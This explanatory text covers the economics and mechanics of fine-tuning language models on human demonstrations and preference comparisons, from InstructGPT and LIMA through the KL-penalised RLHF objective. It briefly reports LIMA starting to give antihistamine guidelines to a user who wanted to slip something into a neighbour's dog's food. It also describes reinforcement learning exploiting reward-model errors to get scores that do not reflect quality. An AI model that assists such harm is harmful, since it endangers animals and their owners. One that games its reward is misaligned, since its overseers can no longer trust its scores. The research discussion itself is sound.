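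On these assumptions, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model studied. The ratio is about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Of the ten developers whose revenue was compared with this cost, eight would have to spend more than a tenth of a year's revenue on the text, and three would have to spend more than a full year's.

The assumed rate is deliberately low and allows no time for thought, research or editing. Kandpal and Raffel estimate that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 at this rate, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. InstructGPT's 620,000 tokens of demonstrated answers, roughly 465,000 words, would cost about $1,000.

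The main objection to the estimate is that the cost of replacing the text is not necessarily what developers owe its writers. People wrote most of this text for their own reasons, and many had already been paid for it or never expected to be. Developers could also train on less text if they had to buy every word, so the total does not predict what they would spend. Kandpal and Raffel are making a moral argument about compensation, and a low estimate of the labour is a reasonable starting point for it. The annotators who write demonstrations are among the few writers whom developers pay directly, and they produce a tiny part of the training text.

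### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

If a developer can afford only so much annotation, it has to choose how much to spend on each kind. With $n_d$ demonstrations at price $c_d$ and $n_p$ comparisons at price $c_p$, the budget is

$$B = n_d c_d + n_p c_p$$

Raghavendra and colleagues looked for the best share of demonstrations in more than 1,000 training runs. They gave models between 100 and 20,000 examples and varied the share from 100% to 0% in steps of 25 percentage points. They trained and tested the main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, separately on summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

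For the comparisons, they mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model or new sampling during training. A second method of this kind gave similar results.

In the main experiments, a demonstration and a comparison were priced equally. With budgets below about 1,000 examples, spending everything on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, putting more of the money into comparisons worked best. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations, a fourfold saving. If a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, the saving is 5.6-fold.

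Spending nothing on demonstrations usually gave poor results, particularly in mathematics. Moving less than a tenth of the budget to them fixed most of the problem.

The researchers then varied the prices for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following. With GPT-4o, a demonstration cost them twice as much as a comparison, and they simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Buying many demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Otherwise, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the remaining money on comparisons. The general case above, at more than 15:1, is outside the range they tested, but it also favors comparisons.

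These results are a weak basis for a fixed rule about buying human answers. Raghavendra and colleagues simulated annotation with existing datasets and, in mathematics, with answers written and scored by GPT-4o, rather than commissioning human answers. They tested only models with fewer than ten billion parameters and treated prompts as free. The best split might be different for RLHF with a reward model, which keeps scoring new answers during training.

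The mathematics comparisons also had a hidden cost, because the researchers generated the answers using a Llama model they had already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations. Even the runs with no demonstrations in their budget therefore depended on those 1,000, which a developer starting from nothing would have to pay for.

### A few good labels or many cheap ones

A limited budget can go toward better labels or more of them. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested this tradeoff on yes/no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on cheap labels, which came from a small language model that was often wrong, and then on good labels, which were the true answers.

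They priced a good label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10 in an invented currency, since the real labels they have in mind would cost far more. The best purchase depended on the budget:

- With $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels. Good ones were too few to teach the model much.
- With roughly $250 to $1,000, a mixture won. At $257, the best mixture was about nine-tenths cheap labels by number, which took up nearly half the money. The model answered 77% of the test questions correctly.
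- With several thousand dollars, it was best to buy only good labels. Accuracy reached 87% at $4,097.

The first cheap labels helped because they were right often enough to improve the model. After a while, more of them added little, and further money was better spent on accuracy. Mallen and Belrose also tried getting good labels only for the questions the partly trained model was least certain about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, but training had to pause while somebody labelled those questions.

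Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 or 1,024 good labels drew out most of the knowledge in Llama 3 70B but did not do so reliably for the 8B model. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten, but OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, so its size may not be why it needed so few.

The closest equivalent for demonstrations would be to collect many quick answers first, then a smaller number of careful ones. Mallen and Belrose did not test this, and written answers may behave differently from yes/no labels. Correct labels on similar questions can outweigh a wrong label, but a hurried written answer also gives the model wording, length and tone to imitate. If most of the cheap writers take the same shortcuts, buying more of their answers would reinforce the habit instead of averaging it out.

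## What a model learns by imitating demonstrations

Demonstrations affect the model only through the supervised loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to each token of the written answers. A few properties of this loss explain much of what the model learns from its annotators, including their mistakes.

### The loss on a short answer

Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the demonstrated answer "Paris." The answer has three tokens: "Paris", the full stop, and a special token that marks the end. Suppose a base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The last is low because a web page with one quiz question often goes on to another. The loss adds up the negative logarithms:

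$$-\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1 \approx 1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30 \approx 4.61$$

The product of the three probabilities is 0.01, the model's chance of writing exactly this answer and stopping. If training raises them to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, that chance rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.18. Half of the original loss came from the end token, so much of what the model learns from this demonstration is when to stop.

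The sum doesn't include the prompt's tokens, though the model reads them. When Meta fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, for example, it set the loss on prompt tokens to zero so that only the answers changed the parameters. Otherwise, training would also teach the model to write users' questions. InstructGPT's annotator-written prompts were so much longer than their answers that they would have made up 92% of the tokens in a loss that included them.

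The less probable a token is under the model, the more it adds to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. The loss is therefore highest where an annotator wrote something the model gave a low probability, whether an apt phrase, a typing error or an unfamiliar name.

### Careful and careless annotators

Suppose 20% of the answers to one kind of prompt are careless, and nothing in a prompt shows which sort of answer it received. If the model writes a careless answer with probability $q$, this choice contributes an average loss of

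$$-0.8 \ln(1-q) - 0.2 \ln q$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 where $0.8/(1-q) = 0.2/q$, which gives $q = 0.2$. A well-fitted model therefore gives careless responses about 20% of the time, as its annotators do. A model that gave them only 5% of the time would have a higher loss, 0.64, so further training on the demonstrations would make it worse by raising that rate toward 20%.

Real models only approximate this. If most of the careless answers were responses to long prompts, the model could learn to be careless with long prompts and careful elsewhere. Developers can also lower the temperature when the model generates text, which makes likely tokens even likelier. This favours the majority habit, which helps in this example but would hurt if most annotators took the same shortcut.

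Meta's researchers made a similar argument about Llama 2-Chat. They wrote that even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write, and that a model fine-tuned on their answers learns to imitate the worst answers too. They added that the best annotators' writing ability caps the model's performance.

The first claim follows from the loss. Meta supports it with a chart of reward-model scores for successive versions of the model, in which the supervised version's worst answers gradually disappear during RLHF. The chart suggests that the supervised version wrote some poor answers, but it may not have learned those mistakes from an annotator.

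Imitating demonstrations does not necessarily limit a model to its annotators' level of skill. That limit would hold for a model that sampled from a perfect copy of its annotators' answers. But suppose many annotators each get a fifth of the questions wrong, and their mistakes fall on different questions. Most of them are right about any given question, so a model that always chose the most probable answer could outperform every annotator. A model can also combine a format it learned from an annotator with knowledge from pretraining that the annotator lacked. A limit is more plausible for skills that few annotators have and that base models seldom show.

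A developer can try to estimate during training which annotators are careless. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for tasks with a fixed set of $K$ possible labels. They give each annotator $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 and treat the annotator's label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{label } y \mid \text{prompt } x, \text{annotator } i) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

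If an annotator picks one of four possible labels and the model gives that label a probability of 1%, raising the probability to 100% would lower the ordinary loss by 4.6. If the annotator has a reliability of 0.1, the same change lowers the loss by only 0.36, so the label has little influence on the model. Training estimates the reliabilities along with the model's parameters, and the only information it requires about the annotators is who gave each label.

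On three datasets with real annotators of uneven quality, the method beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Ghiasvand and colleagues built these tests from the most and least accurate annotators, so the differences in quality were larger than a developer would normally face. They also used small models, with at most 780 million parameters. The formula doesn't apply directly to written answers, because writing a careless paragraph isn't like choosing at random from a short list.

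### Slips in a long answer

During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the annotator's words up to that point, but when it answers a user, it continues from its own words.

If a model has a 1% chance at each token of writing something no annotator would have written there, 63% of its 100-token answers will contain at least one such slip, because the probability of avoiding them all is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the model writes that astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1959, it has to continue from a wrong date, and perhaps no demonstration shows how to do that. The model might then change the dates of other events to match.

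Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for imitation in general. Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will meet the same kind of inputs in use as in training. An imitator's own actions change its later inputs, so the assumption fails and errors compound. They derived a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. In the version given by *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), an imitator that departs from a perfectly consistent expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps loses at most about

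$$\min(H,\ \epsilon H^2)$$

Errors can grow with the square of an answer's length because a longer answer has more places for a slip and more text after each slip that it can affect. If each token has a 0.1% chance of a slip, a 100-token answer has on average about 5 tokens at or after its first slip. A 200-token answer has about 19, nearly four times as many.

This is a worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that errors can compound this badly by constructing tasks that force them to. Errors matter less in ordinary writing, where there is usually more than one acceptable next word and many departures from what an annotator would have written do no harm. Base models have also been trained on plenty of text in which people make mistakes and correct them. The 63% is therefore the share of answers that depart from what the annotators demonstrated, and many of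 those could still be good.

More demonstrations of perfect answers may reduce how often the imitator makes mistakes, but they don't show how to recover from them. Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that train the imitator over several rounds of interaction, so that it experiences the situations its own actions lead to.

### Facts the model does not know

Even a correct answer can teach a model a bad habit. If an annotator knows a fact that the model does not, imitation trains the model to state something that its own knowledge doesn't support. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) attributes this idea to several researchers, including John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, who argued it in 2023.

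One question in the data is "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the base model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. Training can reduce the loss on this example by making the model memorise the answer, or by making it more inclined to name a specific place whenever a question has this form, with or without good grounds. The second change would also affect questions outside the training set, leading the model to hallucinate, or confidently state things it has made up. The opposite mismatch could also do harm, because if an annotator writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered, training discourages a correct answer.

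To test the idea, Gekhman and colleagues turned facts from the database Wikidata into questions with short answers, and first measured which facts Google's PaLM 2-S base model already knew. They asked each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions |
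|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer correct under all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer correct under some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never correct, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answer | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They stopped either when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or after 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised everything.

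The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on new questions fell as it did so. If $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts, a simple formula fits the test results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

When half the dataset is known to the model and half is unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones has an accuracy of 40.6%. If training continues until it has learned the unknown facts too, accuracy drops to 36.4%. The effect was in the same direction but less than half as large on kinds of fact that didn't appear in training.

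Training also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes through a dataset of only unknown facts, it answered 56% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 96% with early stopping.

Stopping training early removed most of the problem. Leaving out the unknown facts then made almost no difference, because the model had learned few of them by that point. Training only on "maybe known" facts, which the model recalls unreliably, gave 43.6% accuracy overall, against 40.5% for training only on highly known facts, so the unreliably recalled facts may be the most useful to train on.

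The experiment used one model and took a drop in accuracy as the sign of hallucination. Its answers were single names or places. A commissioned demonstration may be several hundred words long with only a couple of unfamiliar details, and the formula doesn't predict how much harm those details would do.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings about how the habit spreads. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar examples in training. This suggests that if those training answers admit ignorance, the model may do so too. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Research reviewed in *Gradual Learning* (2024) also found that training on facts the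 model can probably already recall improves accuracy and better preserves its earlier knowledge.

InstructGPT's results complicate the prediction that demonstrations make models invent more. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 28% of them, and supervised fine-tuning raised that to 52%. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 25% to 27%. Most of the gain came from answers that said nothing false but told the user little. In this case, imitation seems to have made the model more cautious but not much more knowledgeable.

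### Numbers, relevance and quality

Besides the content of the demonstrations, a developer has to decide how many to buy. According to the published evidence, the number matters less than one might expect.

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations with FLAN and T0, two much larger collections that researchers had built by adding written instructions to public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and chose the best version using their own reward model. On customers' prompts, both models did about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully designed prompt and worse than the model trained on InstructGPT's demonstrations.

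Ouyang and colleagues describe the supervised model as slightly better than FLAN and T0. The gap looks larger in direct comparisons, where annotators preferred FLAN's answers to the supervised model's 29.8% of the time and T0's 26.8% of the time.

The test favoured OpenAI's demonstrations, however. It used prompts from InstructGPT customers who had contributed nothing to training, but similar customers had contributed. About 57% of customer prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while only about 18% were classification or question answering. Public datasets concentrate on classification and question answering because a program can grade them easily. The comparison shows that 13,000 relevant examples can be more useful than a million less relevant ones, but it gives no reason to think that a million relevant examples would be wasted.

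Supervised fine-tuning lowered some scores on public tests. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension and simple calculation, the largest GPT-3 model's score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 27.5 to 15.8. Some of that decline may come from correct answers that were worded differently, since the measure gives them no credit.

Meta began Llama 2-Chat's supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data, then set aside millions of these examples because it considered them too poor and too uniform for dialogue. It reports that results improved notably with several thousand better examples from its own vendors, and that answers from different vendors could produce models of markedly different quality. Meta published no figures for either effect, so their sizes are unknown. It stopped at 27,540 examples, partly because of a small comparison of human and model-written answers,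 and moved effort to preference comparisons.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for a small dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Most of the answers came from websites: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

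Annotators compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They preferred GPT-4's answers in 57% of cases and liked LIMA's at least as much in the other 43%. They liked LIMA's answers at least as much as those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been through RLHF, in 65% of cases. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on the 52,000 model-written answers in the Alpaca dataset.

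LIMA used only a thousand examples, but their answers were long. Going by the average lengths Zhou and colleagues give, the answers contain about 685,000 tokens before trimming, more than half of them from wikiHow. That is slightly more than the 620,000 tokens in InstructGPT's 14,000 or so answers.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the data for a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT grade the results for helpfulness from 1 to 6:

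- With 2,000 examples from each source, Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something.
- Filtering the Stack Exchange answers improved the average grade by about half a point.
- Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold brought no clear improvement.

The second result doesn't separate quality from style. The filter required a high score from the site's users, but it also removed short answers, very long ones and any written in the first person. ChatGPT may have rated the remaining answers higher because they sounded more like its own. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their two sources differ in more than variety. The third result covers one kind of text, so it doesn't rule out gains from adding new kinds of task.

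More recent work has looked for measurable signs of a useful dataset. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, trained more than 1,000 models on datasets for code, mathematics and general tasks. They found that perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, consistently predicted how effective fine-tuning would be, often better than the surface similarity between the training data and the test. Some datasets helped with the same tasks in every base model, but the effects of others varied a lot. A developer therefore can't assume that the best demonstrations for one base model will be best for another.

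### Style or ability

Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If they are right, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

LIMA's training data at first contained only single exchanges, and the model failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. After the researchers added 30 example conversations and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty examples can hardly have taught the model everything it needed to hold a conversation, but they may have shown it how to use an ability it already had when it had to build on its own earlier answers.

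LIMA was less reliable on safety. Its training set included 13 examples of full or partial refusals, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of 10 that showed malicious intent. When a user said they wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and began to give guidelines for its use. The model learned to handle many plain cases from a few examples, but not to recognise implied harm consistently.

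The main objection concerns tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA version was right 14.7% of the time and the mathematics version 46.5%.

They then used GPT-4o to judge the same answers with LIMA's own comparison instructions. It preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. The LIMA version's answers read like a chatbot's, and this apparently affected GPT-4o's judgments more than correctness did. This weakens the evidence for LIMA, since its main results are preferences between answers to open-ended prompts. GPT-4o judged better on questions that require several steps of factual reasoning, where it preferred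 the specialised model, which was also more accurate.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that performance on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $D^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and task. Each doubling of the examples multiplies the score by the same factor, so more examples still help, but each further gain takes twice as many as the last. The pattern can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%. When they sorted the mistakes, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The continued fall in reasoning errors suggests that fine-tuning either adds to a model's ability to reason or makes it much better at using the ability it has, but these experiments don't show which.

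The disagreement persists partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "ability" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a measure of information. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that uses the model to score at least } \delta \text{ on } T$$

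Under the hypothesis, then, a pretrained model makes a short program enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. The short program could contain an instruction for the model, a small change to its parameters, or a set of demonstrations with the code to train on them. The supervised loss is closely related to the size of a program that contains demonstrations, because the program can use the model's predictions to compress the demonstrated answers. An answer with a probability of 0.01 takes about 6.6 bits, which is the loss of 4.61 from the Paris example converted from nats to bits.

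In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes achieved strong performance on some of the tasks. With models that had only been pretrained, reaching the best scores typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After the later stages of training, much shorter programs reached the same scores.

On this account, each side of the argument is partly right. Pretraining makes good performance possible, but fully achieving it may take far more than 1,000 examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't compute the true shortest program, so the sizes they report are upper limits, and they decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. Their definition also doesn't address whether the added information concerns style or reasoning, which was the original question. For someone buying demonstrations, a few hundred good examples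 may be enough to teach a model the format of an answer, while difficult mathematics or coding can justify many more.

### Why InstructGPT trained for 16 epochs

OpenAI fine-tuned its supervised InstructGPT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the training data, although their loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first. This usually means that a model is memorising its training examples and getting worse at predicting new ones, and developers would normally stop. But Ouyang and colleagues found that further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

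Zhou and colleagues also found that as they trained LIMA, it got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers while ChatGPT's grades for the answers LIMA wrote improved. They trained for 15 epochs and chose a version from between the fifth and the tenth by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts.

Neither group proves why this happens, but a likely explanation is that validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words one person wrote, while a user judges only what the model writes. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and annotators choose each half the time. After one epoch, a model might write A 30% of the time, B 30% and a bad answer 40%. Its average loss is then 1.20. After many epochs, it might write A 94% of the time, B 1% and a bad answer 5%. The loss rises to 2.33 because the model now gives B such a low probability, even though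 it writes bad answers one-eighth as often.

A model like this has lost variety along with its bad answers, and the loss would not show up in the reward model's scores or be noticed by a person judging one answer at a time. Extra epochs also increase the risk from unfamiliar facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, most of the damage from these facts came after the model had started to memorise them. The right number of epochs can't be carried over from one study to the other, because the data, models and learning rates differ.

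OpenAI chose its final supervised models by their reward-model scores because these predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. The supervised models in its comparisons therefore benefited from preference data, even though they were trained only on demonstrations.

OpenAI began reinforcement learning from separate models, not these 16-epoch ones. Ouyang and colleagues trained the starting models for only two epochs and mixed in 10% pretraining text because they found it helped the later training. They also returned to the conventional test, choosing learning rates that gave a low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text.

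## Why reinforcement learning starts from a model trained on demonstrations

Demonstrations keep affecting the model after training on them has stopped. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model writes, so the starting model limits which answers can be rewarded. Models trained on demonstrations also write most of the answers that annotators compare, which affects where the reward model is reliable. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point.

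### How often a good answer turns up

If the model gives a good answer with probability $p$, the chance of seeing at least one good answer in $k$ samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With eight answers sampled per prompt, a good answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in 0.8% of these groups of eight. If demonstrations raise its probability to 0.05, it appears in 34% of them, so training can reinforce it in about 42 times as many groups.

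Eight samples per prompt is a realistic number. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used eight to compare six algorithms on mathematics problems. OpenAI used 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, or roughly eight per prompt, though it spread them over the whole run.

A "good answer" here means any answer that meets the standard. The probability of one exact paragraph is always tiny, but reinforcing one good answer also makes similar answers more likely. A reward model helps too, because it gives different scores to a poor answer and a slightly better one, so the model can improve in small steps. A right-or-wrong check gives every answer the same score when all the sampled answers are wrong, so the model can't learn which ones were closer.

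This explains why only some reinforcement learning needs demonstrations. Base models solve enough mathematics problems for training to start from them directly, as Yue and colleagues did in their main mathematics tests. They report that open projects on code and visual reasoning usually start from instruction-tuned models because starting from a base model has been unstable and less effective. WebGPT is the extreme case because a base model that can't use the browser would produce almost nothing to reward.

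### Where the reward model is reliable

A reward model learns from annotators' comparisons of answers, and supervised models write most of those answers. If these models always use complete, polite sentences, the comparisons show which polite answers people prefer but provide little information about an answer that repeats one word forty times. The reward model will still score that answer, and the score could be high by accident.

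Reinforcement learning makes such accidents more serious because it searches for high scores. As the model's answers move further from those in the comparisons, there is less reason to trust their scores. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty in their summarisation work partly for this reason, and partly to keep the model exploring different answers instead of settling on a single one.

Developers can extend the range of outputs on which the reward model is reliable by collecting new comparisons from the current model and retraining the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took some of InstructGPT's comparisons from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues showed annotators summaries from several sources, including the current model, the initial model and the original Reddit posts. But a behavior missing from all the sources is hard to reward. For example,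 if no demonstration asks the user to clarify a confusing request, the supervised model may seldom ask either, and annotators then have few chances to favor it.

Demonstrations seem to affect the reward model mainly through these answers. OpenAI's final reward model started as a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, but Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from a model trained on the demonstrations. Even on the kinds of answers it was trained on, the reward model made many mistakes. In a test that divided the annotators into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by annotators whose comparisons they had trained on and 70% of choices by the others.

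### The objective and its optimum

Let $p_\theta$ be the model in training, $p_0$ the starting model and $r$ the reward model's score. For InstructGPT, OpenAI maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\left[\ln p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first average is over customers' prompts and the model's own answers to them. The logarithm is positive when the trained model gives an answer a higher probability than the starting model did, and $\beta$ sets how much this lowers the reward. The logarithm's average over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence between the two models. OpenAI added the last term, which rewards the model for predicting pretraining text, to protect abilities that reinforcement learning was damaging.

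Without the last term, the best possible model has a simple form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give it as

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

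*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives $r = \beta \ln (Z p^*/p_0)$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the starting model and leaves

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$$

Training can't change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so the objective is highest when $p_\theta = p^*$.

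Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula multiplies their starting probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 20.1, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Reward | Start without demonstrations | Optimum | Start with demonstrations | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75.7% | 85.1% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 22.6% | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 5% | 47.3% |

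If the best answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, reinforcement learning raises it to only 1.7%, even though its reward is far higher than the others'. If demonstrations first raise its probability to 5%, taking the difference from the worst answer, reinforcement learning then raises it to 47%. The reward model and the penalty are the same in both cases.

An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever that probability is multiplied by. Language models give every sequence a nonzero probability, but many sequences are so improbable that no training run will sample them.

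Korbak and colleagues describe the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The starting model is the prior belief about how to answer, and the reward is the evidence. They concede that this doesn't explain everything seen in practice. Bai and colleagues (2022) had found that the average reward during RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

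### When the penalty is weak or absent

In the three-answer example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the best answer's probability from 1.7% to 20% without any demonstrations, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability above 99.99%. A weak penalty therefore lets a large reward overcome a very low starting probability, at least at the optimum.

With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The starting model still matters, because the probabilities it gives to whole answers also differ enormously. If two answers are each 100 tokens long, a one-point lead just makes up for a starting probability that is 39% lower for a typical token.

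Training also stops long before it reaches the optimum. It can reinforce an answer only if the model has sampled that answer or a similar one, even if the optimal model would give it high probability. The starting model therefore affects what training can reinforce, even when the penalty for moving away from it is too weak to matter.

Some recent methods don't penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Yue and colleagues left this penalty out of their comparison of algorithms, following earlier projects that wanted to avoid constraining the model. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward model, since the objective doesn't reward variety. If the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, all correct answers score equally, and which ones the model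 ends up writing depends on where it started and what it happened to sample.

The case for penalizing movement away from the starting model is stronger with a reward model than with an automatic check, because a check that compares final answers doesn't become less accurate when the model's style changes. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated InstructGPT poorly when $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, was 0 or 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Yue and colleagues tried a strength of 0.001 on mathematics and found that the penalty barely changed the model's accuracy on a single attempt but made it much less likely to solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts. One would expect the opposite if the penalty preserved variety, but they tested only one strength.

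A developer can also keep the model close to its starting point by stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that penalties for KL divergence often made little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. At the same divergence, a penalty raised the reward model's scores but not the quality they were meant to measure. PPO limits each update, so even a run without a penalty moves away from its starting model gradually.

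### InstructGPT, stage by stage

OpenAI started InstructGPT's reinforcement learning from a model trained on demonstrations for two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The demonstration-trained model in its evaluations was trained for 16 epochs. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why they used fewer epochs for the starting model.

A plausible reason is that longer training improves the model's answers on average but leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to choose from. In the earlier example of two equally good answers, the probability of one fell from 30% after one epoch to 1% after many. If the model is sampled eight times per prompt, that answer would appear in 94% of groups after one epoch and 8% after many.

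OpenAI compared starting models trained on demonstrations for one or two epochs, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text mixed in. Only the 10% mixture stood out, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the results didn't seem sensitive to these choices. All the models had trained on the same demonstrations, so the tests don't show what would have happened with worse demonstrations or none.

Annotators liked the answers better after each stage. When comparing the largest models, they preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. These figures are too close to show how much better training on demonstrations was than using a good prompt.

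Results on public tests are less consistent. The table shows results for the largest models, and the prompts for the reading and translation tests contained no worked examples. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage for only one of the two reinforcement-learned models.

| Model | TruthfulQA, true and informative | SQuAD reading comprehension | French–English translation |
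|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 64.3 | 38.9 |
| Supervised model | 27% | 57.7 | 36.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without pretraining text | 75% | 43.7 | 24.2 |
| InstructGPT, with pretraining text | 69% | 59.9 | 34.3 |

Reinforcement learning made reading comprehension and translation much worse. Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the decline, but a stronger KL penalty did not. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value on their smallest model, with plain GPT-3 as the reference, the reading scores still didn't fully recover and the reward fell sharply.

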